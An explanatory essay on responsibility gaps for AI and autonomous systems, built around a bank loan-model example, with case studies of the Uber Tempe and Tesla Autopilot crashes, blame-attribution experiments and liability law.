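A person can be to blame without having control at the moment of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she knew the risk, weighed it and drove anyway. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is in the same position. He cannot predict which accident will happen, but he knows, or should know, what kinds are possible.

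This is a good answer to Matthias's complaint about statistics. Although the bank's managers could not know that the translator would apply, they could know that the model would wrongly recommend refusing about 20 unusual applicants, and that an officer judging alone would have approved 16 of them.

However, taking a risk is not always wrong. If the managers could only have chosen between the officer alone and the model alone, adopting the model would have reduced mistakes overall, and the translator's refusal would have been a foreseeable downside of a reasonable policy. The driver is to blame because she could have taken a bus. The managers also had a better option, since leaving the unusual files to the officer would have reduced mistakes further. They are to blame for not choosing it if they knew or should have known about it. Da Silva reports that Peter Königs calls responsibility gaps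 a "philosophical mirage", arguing that harms result from recklessness or malice by developers or users. That claim is too strong, because careful people also build things that cause harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a more modest claim and accepts that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, assigns responsibility primarily to people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that led to the uncontrolled situation and who expected to benefit personally. Gong claims that every supposed gap includes at least one such person. At the bank, a manager who adopted the model in the hope of a bonus would qualify. But a manager who carelessly installed a bad model at a charity, expecting no personal benefit, seems no less at fault. Expected benefit is a better reason for making someone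 pay compensation than for blaming them.

Others propose that someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply to Sparrow that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous robots do. The bank's chief executive could sign a similar commitment. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by saying so. Da Silva describes a dilemma that Kiener raises for executives and commanders. If the chief executive was already blameworthy, there was no gap to fill, and if she was not, signing cannot make her so. She can still take on duties to explain, apologise and compensate, which may matter more to the translator than anyone's guilt.

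The dilemma assumes that whether a person is blameworthy is settled before anyone decides how to treat her. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the debate about responsibility gaps to an older dispute about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. Some philosophers think these attitudes are fitting only because a person is already responsible. Others think being responsible depends on our practice of holding people responsible. If the second group is right, a society that came to treat such undertakings as binding might change who is responsible, though one executive could not do it alone.

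### Many hands

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to distinguish this problem from a responsibility gap, since several people were responsible and the difficulty is working out how much each was. But Da Silva reports that Philip Pettit uses the same disaster as an example of a gap, because the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. The two interpretations differ on whether the individual faults add up to the blame that the deaths warrant.

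Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI always turns out to be an older problem. Either it is the problem of many hands, or it requires us to accept that groups, and not only individuals, can be responsible. The bank case is an example of the problem of many hands, because developers, managers and the officer each contributed to the translator's refusal.

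Pettit defends the second option with a voting puzzle that also applies to loans. Three reviewers vote on whether a borrower's income is sufficient, her history good and her documents genuine. Each doubts a different point, so each would refuse the loan. But every point passes by two votes to one, and the bank lends to someone who cannot repay. All three can truthfully say they were against the loan. If anyone is to blame, it seems to be the bank, which chose to decide by a separate vote on each point.

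But a responsibility gap can arise even with only one person and no organisation involved. Suppose an engineer working alone designs, trains and runs a learning robot. She takes every reasonable precaution, but it injures a visitor in a way nobody could have foreseen. Matthias's problem remains in this case. Llorca Albareda's reduction therefore seems right for most real cases, including the bank's, but not for every possible one.

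An organisation can also settle in advance who is responsible for what. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility this way. Matthias has also turned to organisations, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Too many responsible people

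Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2025) that numerous people are responsible for the harm AI causes, so there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He accepts that the best systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand. In the case of the translator's refusal, those responsible might include developers who tested only overall accuracy, managers who passed on the 87% figure without asking what lay behind it, and an officer who stopped reading files. Blaming one of them need not reduce the blame the others deserve.

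Even when the list of responsible people is long, each may have made only a small and understandable mistake, and their combined blame may then be less than the harm seems to warrant. By Da Silva's definition, that is a gap. Some people on the list may also owe the translator only an explanation, so many people could have to answer to her without any of them being at fault.

### Whether a gap would be bad

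John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. Some choices are tragic because even the right option does harm that calls for a response, as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. According to Da Silva, Danaher says we can deny that such a choice is tragic, accept the burden of making it, or delegate it. He thinks delegating to a machine is sometimes best even if nobody is then responsible, partly because the machine feels no anguish.

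Most loan decisions are not tragic choices. The translator's application had a right answer, and the bank got it wrong. If an organisation could escape responsibility for tragic choices, it would also be tempted to describe its careless ones as tragic.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives another reason not to fear responsibility gaps. Blame helps to prevent harm and affirms the worth of victims, but a programmer can correct a system without anyone being blamed, and a funeral also affirms the worth of the dead. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned. People who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to be careful, so the programmer may never make the correction. The paper also cites Danaher's earlier warning that people with nobody to blame may look for a scapegoat.

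Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI systems to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken proper care, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures too, provided the risk is fairly distributed and as low as technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet established what proper care means for AI, and that the proposed standard would leave too much of the decision to engineers. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. The bank's developers might honestly consider 87% good enough, but the translator is entitled to a standard that the developers did not set for themselves.

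### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has concentrated on blame and neglected three other things that AI can weaken.

| Gap | What is missing | How AI contributes | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone fairly to blame for a wrong | Complex and unpredictable systems give people good excuses | The developers, the managers and the officer each have an excuse |
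| Moral accountability | People who can explain their conduct to one another | Opaque models and trade secrets hide the reasons | The officer cannot tell the translator why he refused her |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain decisions to a forum | Discretion passes from caseworkers to programmers and private contractors | If the state ran the bank, its officials could not explain a contractor's model to parliament |
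| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm, and can and want to fulfil it | Developers and users may attend only to technical benefits, or lack training | The developers think that checking unusual applicants is somebody else's job |

Each gap can occur without the others. If the model printed clear reasons, the officer could explain the refusal, but there might still be nobody to blame for it. Da Silva therefore objects to treating the four gaps as parts of one problem, since they have different causes and may need different solutions. He would keep the term "responsibility gap" for the mismatch between the responsibility people expect and the amount anyone can justly bear.

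A remedy for one gap may leave another open, but the four gaps also affect each other, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress. If the developers measured the model's accuracy on unusual applicants, the managers could no longer say that they had no way of knowing. Better active responsibility among the developers would close part of the culpability gap by removing that excuse.

### Meaningful human control

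The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had said exactly what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supply a theory. They argue that a person can be present, and even make a real causal contribution, without having meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, for example, has too little information and too few options. Their theory adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which requires people to have a certain kind of control over their actions but doesn't require those actions to be free from ordinary causes. From this account they derive two conditions that designers should try to meet.

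Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The system includes the people and the organisation as well as the software, so the officer can respond to reasons and facts that the model does not. The bank could test for tracking by changing one fact at a time. If proof of five years' steady work makes no difference to the translator's result, the bank is not tracking its own aim of lending to people who will repay. Tracking also fails if the result changes with the translator's surname, which the bank should ignore.

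A bank could never test every relevant fact, and a model that keeps learning may change after the test. It is also hard to say whose reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci begin by mapping everyone whose plans shape a system. In the fatal Uber crash, the legal process focused on the employee at the wheel. They also include Uber, which wanted to test unfinished technology on public roads, and the Arizona authorities, who wanted to attract technology companies. At the bank, the managers want few defaults and the translator wants a fair hearing. A strict cut-off score might track the managers' reasons perfectly and hers not at all, and only moral argument can settle whether that is acceptable.

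Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may fairly hold them responsible for the system, and be able to live up to that role. This requirement is hard to satisfy because often one person has the knowledge and another has the motivation. The bank's developers may know how accurate the model is on unusual applicants, but they never meet one. The officer wants to treat the translator fairly but has not seen the accuracy figure.

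The bank could repair this by giving the officer the figure and enough time to act on it. It could also appoint a senior manager, send her on a course and keep a certificate on record saying she understands the model. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that traceability requirements may demonstrate control only on paper. If the manager never sees a file and has no power to withdraw the model, the bank can easily name her as responsible for a failure she had little chance of preventing.

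Tracing is a condition that must be met for somebody to be responsible. A gap is a case where it isn't met, so tracing doesn't really answer the gap argument. It is more useful before the event, when a designer can use it to work out whose knowledge or authority needs to change. Neither condition requires a person to supervise every decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a driverless car could meet both on a dedicated lane with signs it can read.

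### Three loan officers

Suppose that three officers at different branches each accept the model's recommendation to refuse an applicant like the translator.

The first reviewer had ten minutes for the file. The applicant's contracts were on his desk, he knew how poorly the model did on unusual applicants, and overriding it would have done him no harm. He clicked "refuse" because it was nearly lunchtime. He is to blame, so there is no responsibility gap. His habit of accepting recommendations may have reduced his causal share to zero, but he had control and chose not to use it. The managers may also be at fault for not noticing his habit, but that would not reduce his own fault. The case satisfies the tracing condition, because he understood the model and his duty, but not the tracking condition, because the contracts had no chance of affecting the result.

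The second officer had the same contracts and the same figures, but only thirty seconds a case. At that pace, 1,000 applications take eight hours and 20 minutes. He fits Longo's description of operators who keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. He could press either button, but he had no time to read the contracts first. The main blame belongs to whoever set the pace, if that person knew or should have known what officers were supposed to check. This case differs from the kind Matthias described because the officer lost control to a time limit that a person chose. Blaming the officer alone would make him a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system he hardly controlled.

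He might deserve some blame if thirty seconds was only an average, because spending twenty seconds on each ordinary file would have left him two minutes for each unusual one. That was perhaps enough time to notice the contracts and refer her case to a colleague. If the screen moved on automatically and he had no right to refer cases, his only alternative was to refuse the work, which is a lot to ask of an employee.

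The third officer had plenty of time and full authority, but his screen showed "refuse" without any reasons. Whether he is to blame depends on what else he knew. If he knew the separate figures and could see that the file was unusual, he did not need the model's reasons and should have decided for himself, because he judges unusual files better than the model does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise argue that people who know a system's limits can be culpable for relying on it even if nobody can explain its output.

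If the officer knew only the model's overall accuracy, he had a good excuse. The managers are then to blame if they withheld the separate figures, or the developers if they never calculated them, since an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. Whoever is to blame, the officer still cannot explain to the applicant why he refused her.

The gap argument succeeds in a rarer version of this case. Suppose the model had learned to mark down people of her nationality by combining entries that looked harmless, and no reasonable test would have exposed this. An officer who did the same thing knowingly would deserve blame, but here the officer, the managers and the developers all took proper care and could not have known. The bank would still owe her an explanation, an apology and a new decision. Once somebody had discovered the pattern, anyone who kept using the model unchanged would be to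 blame for the next such refusal.

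## Whom people blame when a shared decision goes wrong

An inquiry with access to the bank's records could determine whether an officer ignored the contracts on his desk or had no time to read them. Journalists, customers and colleagues usually know only what happened and who was closest to it. Researchers have studied whom people blame when they know this little, both in real accidents and in experiments.

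### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that an operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame when the whole system fails. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which could not work without them, handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but whenever one of them did this, the readings became valid again and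 the warning returned, as if he had made things worse. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The official investigation included the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish traces this partly to the way regulators approve autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does that and the plane still crashes, then by that standard only the pilot can have failed. Yet research had long shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly, and that their skills fade while automation does the flying. The bank's rules have the same effect. Because the model only recommends and the officer makes the final decision, every wrongful refusal is officially his mistake.

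Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish suggests three reasons why the technicians were not blamed. The accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians had no sign of trouble except patients' reports of pain. The machine had also failed to work as its designers intended, whereas the Air France autopilot worked as designed when its sensors froze. Elish compares only a few accidents, so these reasons are hypotheses. If the last one is right, the loan officer is more likely to be blamed when the model refuses a translator with irregular fees, because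 the model is working as designed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish expected self-driving cars to create moral crumple zones, and discussed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but would not rule out charges against the driver. Elish wrote before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had finished its investigation. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) provides a detailed record for checking whether the crash fits Elish's label.

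The software detected Herzberg but kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It planned a path around her 1.5 seconds before the crash, but at 1.2 seconds that path was no longer possible. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the car neither braked for her nor warned the driver. By then, the braking that Uber allowed the software to use could not prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking in such cases to the driver.

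The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving because both companies thought the two systems would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact.

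Uber required the driver to watch the road and keep her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake. She put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and phone records show that it was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before impact, just before the sensors detected Herzberg, and looked up with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status, but its log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

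Uber had also made it easier for a driver to stop paying attention. It had stopped putting a second person in each test car. Managers could check camera footage afterwards to see whether drivers were watching the road, but they rarely did. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it.

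The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law forbids the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but a newspaper reader could easily mistake a "probable cause" for a finding of blame.

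Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation, according to ABC15, an Arizona television station.

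The driver's conduct weakens the case for calling her a moral crumple zone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided Herzberg or at least reduced the force of the impact. Herzberg becomes visible on the car's video only about two seconds before the crash, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggests. The driver also had control long before then, when she chose to start watching a show. The Air France pilots, by contrast, were trying to save their plane while its warnings misled them. A driver who had tried to watch the road but whose mind wandered after 19 uneventful minutes would fit Elish's label much better.

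The driver was at fault, but so was Uber. The company had removed the second person from the car, relied on the remaining driver for emergency braking and seldom checked whether she was watching the road. It should have expected that a driver would eventually look away. People who remember the crash only as the story of a driver watching television are right about what she did, but they overlook Uber's responsibility. She is a moral crumple zone only to the extent that she takes the blame for Uber's failures as well as her own.

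### Blame in a team of two

Real accidents differ in too many ways to show whether a machine's involvement changes how people assign blame, but experiments can keep the story the same and change only the machine's part in it. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues did this with stories about cars that a person and a machine drove together. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human driver.

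Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked a similar question about lending. Participants in four studies read about a two-member team that processed loan applications and had made a mistake. Some read about a team of two people, and others about a person and an AI system. The stories did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the person being judged was fully responsible.

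| Study | Participants | Person being judged | Mistake | Points with an AI teammate | Points with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | 602 | Another employee | Falsified finances, leading to unaffordable loans | 65 or 66 | 51 |
| 2 | (same study) | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant | Unaffordable loans | 59 | 48 |
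| 4 | 601 | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | (same study) | Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the person more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. The difference ranged from 7 points to 13 or 14 (the paper gives two slightly different averages for the falsified finances). Mislabelled files produced about the same shift as falsified ones. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, that is, publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The first study's result is only modestly strong, but three further samples showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

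Despite this effect, participants in the first study who had an AI teammate still assigned slightly more responsibility to the AI system (52 points) than to themselves (48). They would have left 59 points to a human colleague. Participants also disagreed more when the teammate was an AI. For the falsified finances, the standard deviation was 23 points with an AI teammate and 11 with a human one. Most people apparently thought that two human colleagues should share the responsibility about equally, but they disagreed about how much a machine could bear.

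Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. In the second study, participants rated the human as having much more freedom to act than the AI system, and this difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point shift. The third study found no sign that people took more responsibility because AI made them feel less valuable at work. In the fourth, participants thought the AI system had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility. The evidence for autonomy is weaker than it looks, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility and may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers. A better test would vary the AI system's authority in the story and measure whether the blame shifted.

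A small survey suggests that professionals also hold their own colleagues responsible even when a machine does all the driving. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at one Japanese fire station who would be most responsible for a crash if nobody on board the ambulance needed to touch the wheel or pedals. For ordinary driving, 21 named the crew on board, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For emergency driving, 19 named the crew. The 18 who named the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility, even though a crew member might be treating a patient at the time.

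Respondents were not told how the crash happened or whether the crew could have prevented it, so some may have imagined an emergency brake. They may also have been thinking of their present jobs, in which a colleague drives. One respondent refused to use automated driving at all if drivers might have to answer for crashes that happened while it was on. Emergency driving lowered respondents' trust in the ambulance, but 30 of the 34 held the same party most responsible in both situations, so trust can evidently change without a change in whom people blame.

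Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite other studies in which participants assigned less responsibility to the human as cars became more automated, partly because the human seemed to have less control. Participants still assigned some responsibility to people in fully automated cars, partly because they expected those people to foresee that the car might cause harm. So people seem to consider the control and knowledge that philosophers require for blame, but they can overestimate how much of either a person had.

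### Feeling responsible

All these participants judged events they had only read about or imagined. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) gave people a task and then asked how responsible they felt for the result. In this preregistered experiment, 274 people each supervised ten simulated drone flights. During each flight the drone had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants an AI system had greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. The correct action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

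Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Faas and colleagues found no significant differences in felt responsibility among the other three groups. Participants with one action made better decisions, but those with two did no better than those with six. None of the arrangements tested therefore improved decisions while giving people a real choice and leaving their sense of responsibility intact.

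No available action could have saved the drone on the tenth flight. Yet people who could choose from several actions felt more responsible than people who had only one, perhaps because they thought a different choice would have worked. Feeling responsible seems to depend on having made a choice, whether or not that choice could have changed the result, so it is a poor guide to how much control a person had.

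It also gives designers a way to make people feel responsible for decisions they do not control. Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, in which none of the options could resolve the situation. Participants could reject every action on the screen, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have helped the drone. The loan officer could have given the translator her loan by pressing the second button, but if the bank penalised every override, the button might mainly make him feel that the decision was his.

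### Punishing people who follow advice

People may say that someone is responsible without being willing to do anything about it. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, therefore made punishment cost money. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a climate charity received 40. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by another person or by the language model GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans, learned what kind of advice each decision-maker had received and could pay to punish the choice. Each point an evaluator spent took three from the decision-maker, and 100 points were worth £4.

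Selfish people who had received no advice lost about 65 pence on average. Those who had followed advice to be selfish lost about 52 pence, and those who had ignored advice to be generous lost about 73. The source of the advice made no detectable difference. Evaluators spent 4.33 points punishing people who followed selfish advice from the AI system, and 4.35 punishing those who followed such advice from a person. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a one-point difference.

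Evaluators held people slightly more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI system than from a person. When they divided 100 points of responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, the decision-maker got 64 points if the adviser was an AI system and 62 if it was a person. Punishment did not follow the same pattern. Leib and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that evaluators may not have wanted to pay for such a small difference, or may have thought less about the adviser because they could punish only the decision-maker. The first explanation is probably the simplest.

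Evaluators also punished generous people slightly more if they had defied selfish advice than if they had received no advice. If customers and managers react in the same way, the loan officer has a reason to follow the model even when he doubts it, because he can expect some leniency for a mistake made by following it and extra blame for one made by overriding it. The selfish choices in the experiment were deliberate, however, and people may be more forgiving of an honest mistake.

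Leib and colleagues also describe experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which people could earn more by lying. People were more dishonest when they delegated the task to an AI system than when they did it themselves. They were also more dishonest when they could give the system a goal or select its training data than when they had to write explicit rules, apparently because vague instructions made the result easier to excuse. A bank manager who would never write a rule against foreign incomes might still tell a model to maximise profit and not ask how it does so. People who accept extra responsibility after a failure therefore do not necessarily behave more responsibly beforehand.

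### Why the results seem to conflict

Working with an AI system made people take more responsibility in the loan studies and less in the drone experiment, and it made no difference to punishment. These results are compatible because the researchers compared different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | How participants responded | Effect on the person's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
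| Nyilasy and colleagues | Whether the teammate was an AI system or a person | Divided responsibility in an imagined case | Higher with an AI teammate |
| Faas and colleagues | How many actions an AI system left available | Rated their own responsibility after a task | Lower with only one action |
| Leib and colleagues | Whether an AI system or a person gave the advice | Paid to punish real choices, then divided responsibility | Same punishment, and slightly more responsibility after AI advice |

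In the loan studies, an AI system replaced a colleague, and participants thought it had less freedom to act than the colleague would have had. In the drone experiment, an AI system was always present, and the participant lost the freedom to act. Both results fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. If the bank replaced a second loan officer with the model, people might blame the remaining officer more for a bad refusal. If it then removed his power to override the model, he would probably feel less responsible.

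The small shift Leib and colleagues found is in the same direction as the one in the loan studies. It may be smaller because the advisers only gave advice and the decision-maker alone made the choice, which left less uncertainty about whom to hold responsible. Leib and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who received advice on an ethical decision felt they shared responsibility to the same degree whether the adviser was an AI system or a person. This suggests that the effect is weak when the machine only advises.

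Ratings also depend on whom people are judging. In the last loan study, participants gave themselves about nine points less than they gave another employee in the same position, a difference about as large as the effect of the AI teammate. Participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 56 points, and participants judging someone else with a human teammate gave that person 55. A researcher who compared only those two groups would wrongly conclude that the AI teammate made no difference.

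The studies also used different scales. In the loan studies, participants split points between the human and the AI system, so giving less to one meant giving more to the other. Faas and colleagues asked for separate ratings of the overseer, the AI system and its developer, so a participant could hold all of them fully responsible or none of them. Their participants gave the AI system and its developer about equal responsibility. If the loan studies had included the developer or the bank's managers, participants might have given them some of the points that went to the employee.

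Imagining a failure is also different from being involved in one. A person who reads that his team discriminated against borrowers loses nothing by accepting responsibility, and may want to seem like someone who accepts it. The drone overseers had just watched a simulated crash, and the evaluators in the punishment experiment gave up money, but none of the participants in these studies risked a job or a prosecution. An officer who expects a disciplinary hearing may be much less willing to accept responsibility than the participants in the loan studies were.

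### Whom people should blame

Evidence about whom people blame does not show who deserves blame. Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split of blame as the correct answer in their stories because nothing in them indicated which teammate was at fault. That is reasonable for two human colleagues. But if an AI system is not a moral agent, as Porter and colleagues argue, it cannot deserve half the blame, and participants may have been right to give it less.

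They were not necessarily right to assign the remaining blame to the human. A careful officer does not become careless because his colleague is a machine. The blame that a negligent human colleague would have deserved may belong to the developers or managers, or to nobody. A moral crumple zone can arise just because people feel that somebody must be at fault and the rating scale includes only one human.

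An inquiry at the bank could guard against this by asking whether it would blame the officer as much if a colleague with the same record of accuracy had made the recommendation. If not, it should be able to give a reason. One good reason would be that the bank had assigned him to check the model and given him the means to do so, whereas he had no duty to check a colleague. The teammates in the loan studies had the same tasks as each other, so participants did not have this reason.

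The inquiry should also be careful about confessions. Participants in the loan studies accepted responsibility for failures even though the stories described no error by them, and they accepted more when their teammate was an AI system. An officer who says that a refusal was his fault may be right, or he may be taking on blame that belongs to the people who set his pace or withheld the figures for unusual applicants. Conversely, the officer who clicked "refuse" because it was nearly lunchtime might sincerely feel that the model had decided, though he had the time and authority to decide for himself.

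In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that attributes accidents to the way people, machines and organisations interact. Accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, so an investigator who stops at the operator's error may miss what will cause the next accident. Kroll and colleagues recommend generally assuming that operators acted in good faith and made the best judgements they could with the information they had.

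Investigators can sensibly start from this assumption, but the evidence can overturn it. It does not describe a test driver who was streaming a television show. Preventing the next crash also does not depend on deciding how much blame she deserved. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car, began monitoring drivers' attention as they drove, and kept Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving. Those measures would protect pedestrians from an inattentive driver, whether the cause was carelessness or boredom.

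## How liability law divides the loss

Even when an inquiry blames nobody, someone has to bear the cost of the harm. The victim bears it unless the law shifts it to someone else, sometimes to a person or company that did nothing wrong.

### What a victim must prove

| Rule | What the victim must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (fault) | The defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her loss | The careless person or company |
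| Strict product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused her loss | The manufacturer, even if it took care |
| Vicarious liability | An employee wronged her in the course of his work | The employer, even if its managers did nothing wrong |

Under comparative fault, a court divides a loss among several parties, who may include the victim, by assigning each a percentage of the fault. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all the defendants' shares from any one of them, who must then try to recover the rest from the others. The difference matters most when a defendant has no money.

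Vicarious liability requires a human wrongdoer, and a model is not an employee and cannot be negligent. If the bank removed the loan officer and let the model decide, an applicant would have to show that the bank itself had been careless in choosing, testing or supervising the model.

Courts can reach that result easily when the facts are simple. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. He could prove the mistake by comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's web page, whereas a refused borrower has nothing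 similar to compare the model's score with.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* was the first case in which a federal jury reached a verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that neither side seriously disputed before trial.

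On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Away from highways, the system limited the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no warning of them and did not brake. It drove through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

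McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. He knew that stopping at signs was his job. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla had some warning that McGee might not be watching the road. When a driver ignored repeated alerts to pay attention, the car recorded a "strikeout" and turned Autopilot off until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, and often pulled over, reset the system and drove on. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one alert away from a second.

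The plaintiffs sued Tesla for selling a defective product and failing to warn about its dangers. McGee had settled with them for an undisclosed sum, so he was not a defendant, but the jury still had to decide his share of the responsibility. In August 2025 it found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), the jury valued the parents' loss at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million.

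| Loss | Full amount | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

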